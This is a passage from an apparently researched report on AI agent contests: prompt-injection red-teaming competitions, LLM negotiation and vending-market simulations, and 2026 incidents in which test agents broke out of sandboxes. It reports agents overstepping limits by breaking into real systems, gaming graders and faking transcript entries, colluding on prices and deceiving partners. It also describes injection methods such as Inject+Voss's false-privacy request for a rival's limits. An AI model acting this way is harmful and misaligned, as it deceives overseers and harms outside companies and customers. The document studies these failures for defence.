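Other scoring rules produced different behaviour. The SaTML contest favoured attackers who extracted the most secrets in the fewest scored attempts, which discouraged guessing. LLMail-Inject gave larger rewards for harder levels and for solving them early. A contest organised for *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave each successful attack 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. It also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and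 participants could take that prize from one another by finding a shorter attack. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation, but these rules also rewarded people for trimming an attack that already worked. A real attacker has little reason to care about length and may prefer a longer message that looks more natural.

### Fooling the judge

Organisers have to judge most attempts automatically because there are so many. The simplest method is to check what the agent did. In the late-2025 contest, a program compared the agent's actions with the harmful action specified in the scenario, such as changing a particular file. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 for concealment, and sometimes for misleading the user.

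The language model that judged the attacks could also be a target for prompt injection, because it read text that an attacker had influenced. The organisers removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the model saw it. This prevented direct injection, but an attacker could still try to make the agent write a reply that would influence the judge. Most scenarios also required a program to confirm the action, so fooling the language model alone would not have been enough. The language model was the only judge in two of the 41 scenarios.

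*GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, likewise concludes from two case studies that evaluators must look beyond the agent's replies to verify an attack's outcome. For example, an agent might report a payment it never made.

Automated attackers can learn to exploit the way they are judged. Nasr's group trained a model to attack a defence called StruQ and scored the model by how likely the target was to output a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

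Appeals to human reviewers correct only some judging errors. In Gray Swan's spring contest, an AI system made the first decision and government experts reviewed appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal when the system wrongly rejected their attacks, but not when it wrongly accepted them. Organisers could catch some of the wrongly accepted attacks by also reviewing a random sample of those the system accepted.

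### Attacks that work on other models

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian's group replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the late-2025 contest against models other than the ones they were designed for. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

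Part of this asymmetry comes from selection. An attack had to beat the most resistant model to be among the 44, so it was likely to be strong. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and adapt it for another. But a general weakness still best explains why some attacks worked almost unchanged on models from several companies. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports that models' vulnerability did not consistently follow their general ability. A buyer who chooses the most capable model may therefore not get the most secure one.

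Newer models are often harder to attack. The same 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Replayed emails from LLMail-Inject made GPT-4o use its email tool without permission in 58% of cases and GPT-5 in 23%. These figures do not measure how well the newer models would resist new attacks written by people who had studied them.

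Old attacks can also help produce new ones. Abdelnabi's group had GPT-5.4 sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 types and write 500 new attacks from the resulting guide. Without refinement, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

### When the attacker moves second

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested whether 12 published defences could withstand attackers who adapted to them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually after testing them against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues used several methods in which the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds, and modifies the most promising versions. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

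The table shows some of their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive attacker was another language model with up to 800 tries per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as untrusted) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
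| PromptGuard (text classifier) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (text classifier) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON blocked every attempt at the fixed attack. PIGuard was also the most effective defence against the adaptive attack, but it prevented the agent from doing almost half the work it could otherwise do. Results also varied by model. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time with spotlighting.

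The contest organised for this study had more than 500 participants, who beat every challenge. Both people and the automated attacker tried 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. People collectively succeeded in all 29, the automated attacker in 69%, and the best individual who tried all 29 in 75%. This is weak evidence that people are still the better attackers, because hundreds of people have an advantage over one automated run and language models have improved greatly since 2025.

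Attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, varied widely between tests. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had a reported success rate of 2%, compared with 32% for replayed emails from LLMail-Inject and 96% for the adaptive attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The tasks differed, but the pattern is consistent with overfitting to familiar attacks.

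One reasonable option for defenders is to combine defences, as in the second phase of LLMail-Inject. Nasr's group got past other combinations of detectors but did not attack that one. In five weeks, 218 new participants failed to beat it, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that it would withstand a longer or better-informed attack.

The other answer is to restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. In a design such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before reading any outside material, so an injected instruction cannot add a new action. Nasr's group left such designs out of their main test because most of the attacks would certainly have failed, but they note that these designs suit only some tasks. They are hard to apply to bargaining, because an agent has to read an offer before it can decide how to answer. A fixed plan could still prevent a buyer's agent from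 paying anyone except the seller, but it could not stop a seller's message from persuading the agent to pay too much.

### Attacks outside a contest

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a public test of a working assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. Participants emailed the assistant to try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of the emails succeeded. At the 0.5% success rate measured for Opus 4.5 in the late-2025 contest, about 30 emails would have succeeded.

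The newer model is one possible reason. Another is that Irarrázaval's attackers had far less information, since the assistant was instructed not to reply to emails, while Gray Swan's participants could see the conversation, tailor their messages to it and watch the result. Dziemian's group regard their own rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one message. Irarrázaval's result may overstate the assistant's resistance to attack. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably in a security exercise. It also read emails in batches at first, so an obvious attack made it suspicious of the emails that followed.

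The advice to test defences against adaptive attackers holds across models and contests, but attack success rates do not transfer well. They depend on how much attackers can see, how often they can try and what the agent is doing.

These contests also leave out most of what happens in a market, because nearly all of them have people attack one agent at a time, with no rival agents, prices or repeated dealings. LLMail-Inject did not penalise failed attempts, so a participant could fail hundreds of times and still win. In a market, a seller that tries to inject instructions into a buyer's agent could lose the sale, and future sales too if the buyer warns others. But sellers' agents could send such instructions to thousands of buyers without any person writing them, and one agent in a negotiation contest used prompt injection against its opponents.

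## Bargaining and trading contests between language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

An agent in the MIT AI Negotiation Competition, held online in February 2025, used prompt injection against its opponents. Entrants each wrote a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, for a language model that negotiated for them, whereas entrants in earlier negotiation leagues had written programs that exchanged formal offers. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues modelled the contest on Axelrod's, with a round robin among the submitted strategies (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025).

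### 197 prompts for one model

The contest had 278 participants from more than 40 countries, 197 of whom submitted a prompt for the final. Every prompt ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A thousand negotiations over a chair cost about 39 cents on this model, compared with $4.89 on the larger GPT-4o. Because the organisers wanted the results to reflect the entrants' ideas and not the model's default behaviour, they began every agent's instructions with a request to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely on the advice that followed.

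Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. They then submitted an agent for the first round, an unseen negotiation over the price of a table. After getting their results, they had five days to practise in a new environment, which added a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. The final consisted of a chair sale, a rental contract and an employment contract. Only the employment contract was a new kind of problem, since the chair sale was much like the lamp sale and entrants had practised on a rental. Each pair of agents met twice in every scenario, once in each role. There were 64,262 negotiations in the first round and 115,836 in the final, 180,098 in total.

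In the chair sale, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair back to a shop for $40. Any price in between left both better off than no deal. At $100, for example, the seller gained $60 and the buyer $20. If they made no deal, both scored zero. The two contracts covered several issues, so each side could concede issues that mattered less to it in return for gains on those that mattered more. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and received 500 if there was no deal.

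Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much the two sides created together, how few messages they needed, and how the counterpart rated the experience. The ratings came from AI agents, which answered a standard questionnaire about the fairness of the process, the outcome and the relationship.

### Why warm agents did well

About a third of the negotiations in the final ended without a deal, which had a large effect on the scores. In a chair sale, the two sides' gains add up to $80 whatever the price, so an even split gives each side $40. The agent that reached deals most often did so in 86% of its chair negotiations, and would have averaged $34.40 if it had split the gains evenly every time. The agent that reached deals least often did so in only 40%, and would have averaged $32 even if it had taken the whole $80 in each deal.

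Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). In the rental negotiation, where agents averaged about 1,900 points, their estimates imply that agents whose prompts were rated 50 higher for warmth earned about 226 more points. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, the agents with warmer prompts earned about 90 fewer points. Warmer agents thus accepted slightly worse terms but reached more deals. In the chair sale, agents whose prompts were rated 50 higher for dominance earned about $4 more per deal, with no clear change in how often they reached one.

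Results varied widely around these averages, and warmth and dominance together accounted for at most 1% of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations in the final. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so cold prompts may have done badly for other reasons. For example, one prompt that scored zero for warmth consisted only of an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible.

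The Art of the Deal, a similar case, was an agent prompted to lie, threaten and never settle. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it because of these tactics. But in the one transcript that Vaccaro and colleagues print, it let slip that the shop would pay only $40 for the chair and insisted on $140 from a buyer who could get one for $120. A polite seller asking the same price would have lost that sale too. Therapist 2.0, whose prompt scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, combined sympathetic questions with extreme opening offers and did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

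Warmth only loosely resembles what Axelrod called niceness, though Vaccaro and colleagues compare the two. A nice program never defected first, which helped it because the same two programs met again on the next move. The MIT agents met anonymously and kept no memory of earlier negotiations, so friendliness could help only within a single conversation. Warmth has a further limit, according to Jared Curhan, who helped run the contest, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

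Hard bargaining can also work in other formats. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals, which the others often rejected, but still gained the most. A likely reason is that a rejected proposal does little harm when there are other players and later chances to trade, whereas an MIT agent that drove away its only counterpart got only its fallback.

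The entrants seem to have expected toughness to win. As a group, the 157 who submitted prompts in both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant ones after seeing the first results. The graduate students who revised their trading agents in 2008 also made them less reliable partners after each tournament.

### An injection aimed at a rival's limits

Inject+Voss was the agent that attacked its opponents. It first asked for an offer on every term. It then sent a fixed message asking the other agent to list its first, second, and best and final offers, falsely claiming that the list would not be visible. If the other agent complied, Inject+Voss accepted the final offer. If not, it answered each proposal with "how am I supposed to do that?", a phrase from the negotiation author Chris Voss, and accepted an offer only after the other side had repeated it five times.

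Vaccaro and colleagues report that the method came second among all agents for value claimed. Its designer, Taivo Pungas, writes in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that it took first place in the prize category for that measure. But it was in the bottom 12% for how counterparts rated it, which kept it from winning overall because the main ranking balanced the two measures.

The ratings in Vaccaro and colleagues' study seem to have depended mostly on whether the two sides reached a deal. Ratings after a successful chair sale averaged about 5.7 and hardly varied from one agent to another. The average over all chair negotiations, including failures, was 4.96, which implies an average of about 3.4 when there was no deal. An agent that refuses everything until it has heard the same offer five times will often fail to reach a deal, and that alone could have put Inject+Voss near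 the bottom. Vaccaro and colleagues instead read the low ratings as evidence that exploitation damages relationships, but a victim that revealed its limit and got a deal may have been quite satisfied.

Ratings may not deter manipulation that a counterpart doesn't notice. A counterpart can see when an agent is stubborn and mark it down, but if the counterpart never learns that it gave away its limit, it has no reason to lower the agent's rating.

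### Quirk or security hole?

Some features of the contest made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. The model, GPT-4o-mini, was small even at the time. Pungas found that the organisers' software passed rivals' messages to it as "user" messages, which normally carry requests from the person the model is serving. Entrants did not know this when they wrote their prompts. The instruction to forget everything about negotiation may also have helped, since negotiators learn early to keep their limits secret.

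Other evidence suggests that the weakness does not depend on these details. While testing, Pungas often got agents to reveal their approximate limits by saying that he had lost the paper with their offers on it. That trick doesn't require a false claim about who can see the answer. In the public red-teaming contests, injections also worked on models from many companies, in software that handled outside text in different ways. So the vulnerability is real, but the contest doesn't show how often the attack would work against a current model in a carefully built system. Someone could measure that by replaying the same prompts on newer models, with rivals' messages passed in separately as untrusted text.

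Pungas recommends leaving conversation to the language model and giving arithmetic and limits to ordinary software, which can refuse any deal outside set bounds. He works for Pactum, which sells AI negotiation, so he has an interest in this advice. But the reasoning is sound, because an agent cannot leak a limit that only the checking software holds.

The shared model also limits the other conclusions. Using one model let Vaccaro and colleagues attribute differences in results to the prompts, as they intended. But it also gave every opponent the same weaknesses, so one trick could work against all of them, which would not happen in a market where agents run on different models. Grateful and positive language may also affect GPT-4o-mini in particular. In the final, the organisers gave each agent 392 negotiations per scenario and found that rankings settled after about 200. This many negotiations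 removes luck from the rankings, but they still depend on which agents entered. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark in which different models bargain live, reports performance at the level of business-school students and notable differences in behaviour between models, differences that a contest on one model cannot reveal.

A related problem is that AI agents gave the ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the method by comparing 228 people's ratings of other negotiations with the AI's ratings of the same transcripts. The correlation was 0.576, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

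### A winner that prepared in private

The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, told the model to write a long analysis before bargaining and to keep it from the counterpart. The analysis covered the model's role, its objectives in order of importance, the worst terms it would accept and what the other side probably wanted. NegoMate came first for points earned in the two contract negotiations, second for counterparts' ratings and third for value created.

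In one published chair sale, NegoMate privately planned to accept no less than $100, and the chair sold for $100. During the negotiation, it said it accepted the buyer's offer of $100, although the buyer had offered $90, and then asked for $110. Newer models usually reason through a problem before answering without being told to, so a prompt like NegoMate's would probably give a smaller advantage today. Writing out a plan also creates a security risk, because a rival's prompt injection can extract more when the plan is in the same conversation as the rival's messages.

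### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

A round robin tests agents only against what other entrants submit. The organisers of the Concordia contest, part of the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, wanted to test whether agents could cooperate with kinds of partners they had never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) explains the design, which follows the earlier Melting Pot contests.

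The agents took part in five kinds of simulated situation: choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. They acted by describing in words what they were trying to do. A program called the game master then determined the outcome and sent each agent a description of what it could observe. As in the MIT contest, all entrants used the same language model. They submitted only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or reorganise information before passing it to the model. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement partly so that entrants with more money couldn't win by using a better model.

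The organisers supplied background agents with simple characters, such as naive altruists, stubborn agents, and agents that cooperated only if others did. They mixed these with an entrant's agent in two ways. In *resident* mode, a five-player scenario might have four copies of the entrant's agent and one background agent, which tests whether the copies keep cooperating with each other when the fifth player does not cooperate. In *visitor* mode, the numbers are reversed, and the entrant's single agent has to work out how the others do things and fit in.

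In resident mode, copies of one agent could recognise each other by a prearranged phrase, as Southampton's helpers did by their opening moves, and cooperate only among themselves. The contest had some protection against this. Entrants practised on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the final agents on held-out ones. The five best then played one another, and an agent that cooperated only with its own copies would gain little in that stage.

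The ranking before the last stage used Elo ratings, which cannot show cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that would have beaten the finalists could therefore have failed to qualify.

Some agents negotiated reasonably well, but they struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm, for example by responding to somebody who broke it. Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents fell well short of the generalisation that reliable cooperation requires. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the scores are poor evidence about current agents. The design remains more useful, because visitor and resident modes can show whether an agent's success depends on the agents around it.

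Smith and colleagues decided beforehand which actions counted as cooperative, then scored each agent by the share of players who took them. This avoids comparing one player's gains with another's, but it ignores effects on people outside the game. Workers who hold out together for better pay must trust one another, as must shopkeepers who agree to raise prices. An agent that learned to find mutual gains among workers could apply the same skill among shopkeepers, at their customers' expense.

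### Markets with customers in them

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source market simulation in which some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. A consumer's agent searches for businesses, makes inquiries, may negotiate, and pays. Because the consumers and businesses are invented, the researchers know what each customer wanted and can calculate how much everyone gained in total. They also use the simulation to look for bias and vulnerability to manipulation.

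The MIT organisers assigned each agent its counterpart. When agents choose their own, manipulation can also harm sellers outside the negotiation. A misleading message to a buyer's agent may get the seller a better price and may also divert the sale from an honest rival with a better product. The buyer and the rival then both lose, possibly without finding out. Organisers can detect this loss by measuring total gains across the market, but not by scoring each negotiation separately.

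### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built a market in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. This market is the Arena version of the company's single-agent test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. In the single-agent test, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with suppliers, some of which try to take advantage of it. The score is the average result over five runs.

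Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in the single-agent test, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made just under $5,500. In the Arena, agents started price wars, tried to manipulate suppliers, and formed a cartel. Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude credited its own coordination efforts for the increase.

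In a later test, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed over a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of what happened next. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and told the others that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. After they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

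A simplified market shows why the agreement was fragile. Suppose 300 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal.

| | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| Sol charges $2.14 | $192 | $0 |
| All three charge $1.50 | $0 | $0 |

Sol gives up a cent a bottle and gets three times as many customers. If its rivals react the next day by selling at cost for good, Sol ends up with $192 from its one day of undercutting. Keeping the agreement would have earned it $65 a day, or $195 by the end of the third day. In a market that lasts a year, undercutting pays only if the rivals are slow to notice or forgive it, if stock is about to run out, or if the market is about to end and rivals have little time to retaliate. Axelrod hid the last move from his entrants for this last reason.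 Real customers would be less sensitive to a one-cent difference, which would reduce the gain from undercutting.

Despite its manoeuvre, Sol finished behind Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Price-fixing doesn't reliably lead to a high score either, since Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed.

### Did the instructions produce the cartels?

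The February agents had been told to maximise profits at all costs, according to the Futurism headline, and their score was their dollar balance. Overcharging customers did not lower an agent's score, and no authority fined cartels. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* argues that competition, a messaging channel and weak oversight together explain why the models behaved worse in the Arena than alone. It also notes that the models knew they were in a simulation.

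The Arena results show that current models can organise a cartel and will do so when told to maximise profit. A business might well give an agent that instruction and assume it will obey the law, so an agent that needs every prohibition spelled out is dangerous. One could also read the results as good play in a game, since bluffing is accepted in poker and ANAC awarded points for deception in 2026. To learn how much the instruction matters, Andon Labs would have to run the same models with and without the words "at all costs", and again with a rule against price agreements and a fine for breaking it.

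Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, come closer to such an experiment. They had language models set prices repeatedly in a market with two sellers, and compared three kinds of oversight. One only recorded the agent's decisions, one asked it to revise a price once, and one could veto a price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Requests for revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three. An organiser who tested a safeguard on one model could therefore badly misjudge its effect on another.

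Anto and Vazquez studied tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without discussing it. They cite earlier work in which pricing agents gradually arrived at such prices on their own. Blocking email between sellers would therefore stop agreements like Sol's but might not bring prices down. It would also remove the best evidence of collusion, since Sol's emails contain the proposal. Slany and Kienreich had only the programs' moves to go on when they suspected collusion in 2005.

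### Agreements that take effect

Nothing in the Arena forced agents to keep to $2.15. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) enforces deals in a simulation of six trading countries. Agents bargain in ordinary language over tariffs and shares of each other's imports, but a deal takes effect only after both sides sign it and a program checks the terms. The program rejects invalid deals, such as those naming a product that the two countries don't trade, and carries out valid ones as far as capacity allows. A country that has promised 100 tonnes to each of two partners but can produce only 120 will deliver less than it promised, even if it negotiated sincerely.

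An agent's agreement rate was a poor guide to how much it benefited. A language model with a standard prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but had an economic score of 57.1. TACTIC, an agent that Kong and colleagues designed to learn from the outcomes of its earlier deals, scored 68.8. Over 20 successive games its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that couldn't carry lessons between games reached 65.2. Kong and colleagues built both the test and the agent that did best in it, so testing other researchers' agents would give a fairer comparison. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the MIT findings, where warm agents owed much of their success to reaching more deals and no one had to deliver anything afterwards.

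These contests differ in who controls the agents, whether an agent can build a reputation and what happens to a promise:

| Contest | Who controls the agents | Do identities persist? | Do agreements bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT competition | 197 entrants, all using one model | No, each negotiation is anonymous | Yes, a deal settles the score |
| Concordia | Entrants, plus the organisers' background agents | Partners in the final tests are unfamiliar | The game master decides what follows |
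| Vending-Bench Arena | Andon Labs, using several companies' models | Yes, under pseudonyms for a simulated year | Price agreements do not |
| TradeWar | The researchers | Yes, over five simulated years | Yes, once signed and checked |

Only the first two contests had entrants with something to win or lose. In the Arena, models from rival companies competed, but one organisation ran them all and nobody's money was at stake, so deception carried little risk. By contrast, a firm whose agent organised a cartel would risk a fine and the loss of its customers' trust, so it would have reason to correct the agent before the next year began.

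Kong and colleagues list several other recent simulations. AgenticPay tests whether buyers and sellers can agree on workable deals, and CoffeeBench models a supply chain. Cattle Trade and SidConArena combine bargaining with auctions or production.

### Shops with real money

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests. Staff restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked. Distill Intelligence reports that a later agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales in a physical shop and accepted a loss on one event for the publicity.

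People exploited or confused some of these agents in ways that no simulated customer had. According to Briefly, in a December 2025 test by Anthropic and *Wall Street Journal* journalists, one agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 while a second acted as its chief executive. The kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined. The supervising agent did not prevent this, perhaps because the same people could persuade both.

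These shops had real customers but no rival agents, so they offer no evidence on whether agents would fix prices when real money is involved. Large companies are closer to that situation. MIT Sloan says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. The contracts are binding and the same suppliers return the following year, so an agent that tricked a supplier into revealing its lowest price could cost its owner more in later negotiations than it gained in the first.

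## Agents that broke out of their tests in 2026

The agents in the vending machine simulations could not harm real customers. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. The tests were evaluations by AI developers, with no entrants or prizes, but they resembled contests in that agents worked separately on set tasks.

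### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from one shared service.

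METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July, an agent stuck on its task used the shared service to post a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had also found a way onto the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

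According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first such message during training on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed similar activity later that month. The people who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant the messages were. They fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but agents were communicating again by 8 July. Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents.

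### Agents in search of the scoring rule

In earlier contests, people looked for loopholes in the scoring and wrote programs to exploit them. In July, the agents looked for loopholes themselves, mostly because they had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

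Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They kept working because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the grader would also check the transcript, the record of an agent's work, and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the grader or alter the transcripts, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

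OpenAI's version of the grader had no second check. METR concludes that the agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had, and OpenAI found that their extra work did not raise their scores.

Hidden measurements led honest entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge to make poor choices about patches. In this case, agents broke into another company's servers because they guessed wrong about the scoring. Telling them how they were scored might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would then have recorded faked answers as successes. The impossible tasks were a more basic problem, since an agent that correctly reported that its task was impossible would still have failed it. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

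### Cooperation that nobody arranged

Southampton's helpers sacrificed themselves in the prisoner's dilemma because their designers had programmed them to. Nobody told the ExploitGym agents to do this, but some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In one series of experiments, agents arranged for details about the grader to reach the group after they had submitted their answers and shut down, so they could not benefit from the results themselves.

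Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured those who hesitated. One agent with a large computing budget left was reluctant to end its run early. It finally agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

That remark suggests the sacrifices were smaller than they appear. Many volunteers had already seen the flag for their task and expected the grader to disqualify them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. Even so, METR did not notice any agents that took help while leaving the shared work to others. Shalizi had predicted that rebels of this kind would undermine a team like Southampton's.

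About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks and believes the agents carried this behaviour over to tasks they were meant to do alone. The incident therefore shows that copies of a model can start cooperating without a prearranged password, but not that agents from rival companies, working for owners with opposing interests, would do the same.

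The agents also organised themselves. They assigned one another tasks and used words such as HOLD and VETO to control shared equipment. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing keys for signing their messages, so that others could check who had sent them. These arrangements often failed. Agents ignored requests to pause, and one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

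Some agents refused to take part, writing that the attack was unethical. Another first reasoned that it should not harm outside systems, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing that agent alone might have recorded only its initial restraint.

### How certain are the motives?

METR's figures for the number of agents and messages are well supported. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They could trace well over 95% of a random sample of messages to the agents that sent them.

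The evidence about motives is weaker. It comes from each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself as it works. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The reviewing agents classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. When they had to choose a main motive for each, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

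METR did not check these classifications carefully, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack, did the classifying, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture. OpenAI instead emphasizes attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. The agents were clearly interested in the scoring, but METR's view that this was their main motive is only its best reading of ambiguous evidence.

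OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, and it could remove confidential details from the report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

Some agents had also altered the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes METR found were all small and obvious tests, but it might have missed more skilful ones. An organiser who awards points based on logs would have the same problem if agents could access the logging system.

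### Models told that nothing was real

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it added a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

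| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
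| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Each of these models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. In July the company said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

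The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from various points in its transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier work, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

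These experiments are stronger evidence than METR's classifications because they show which changes affect behaviour. They do not establish what the model believed, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about that.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original instructions had not said which systems it was allowed to attack. A clear list might have prevented this break-in, but it would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

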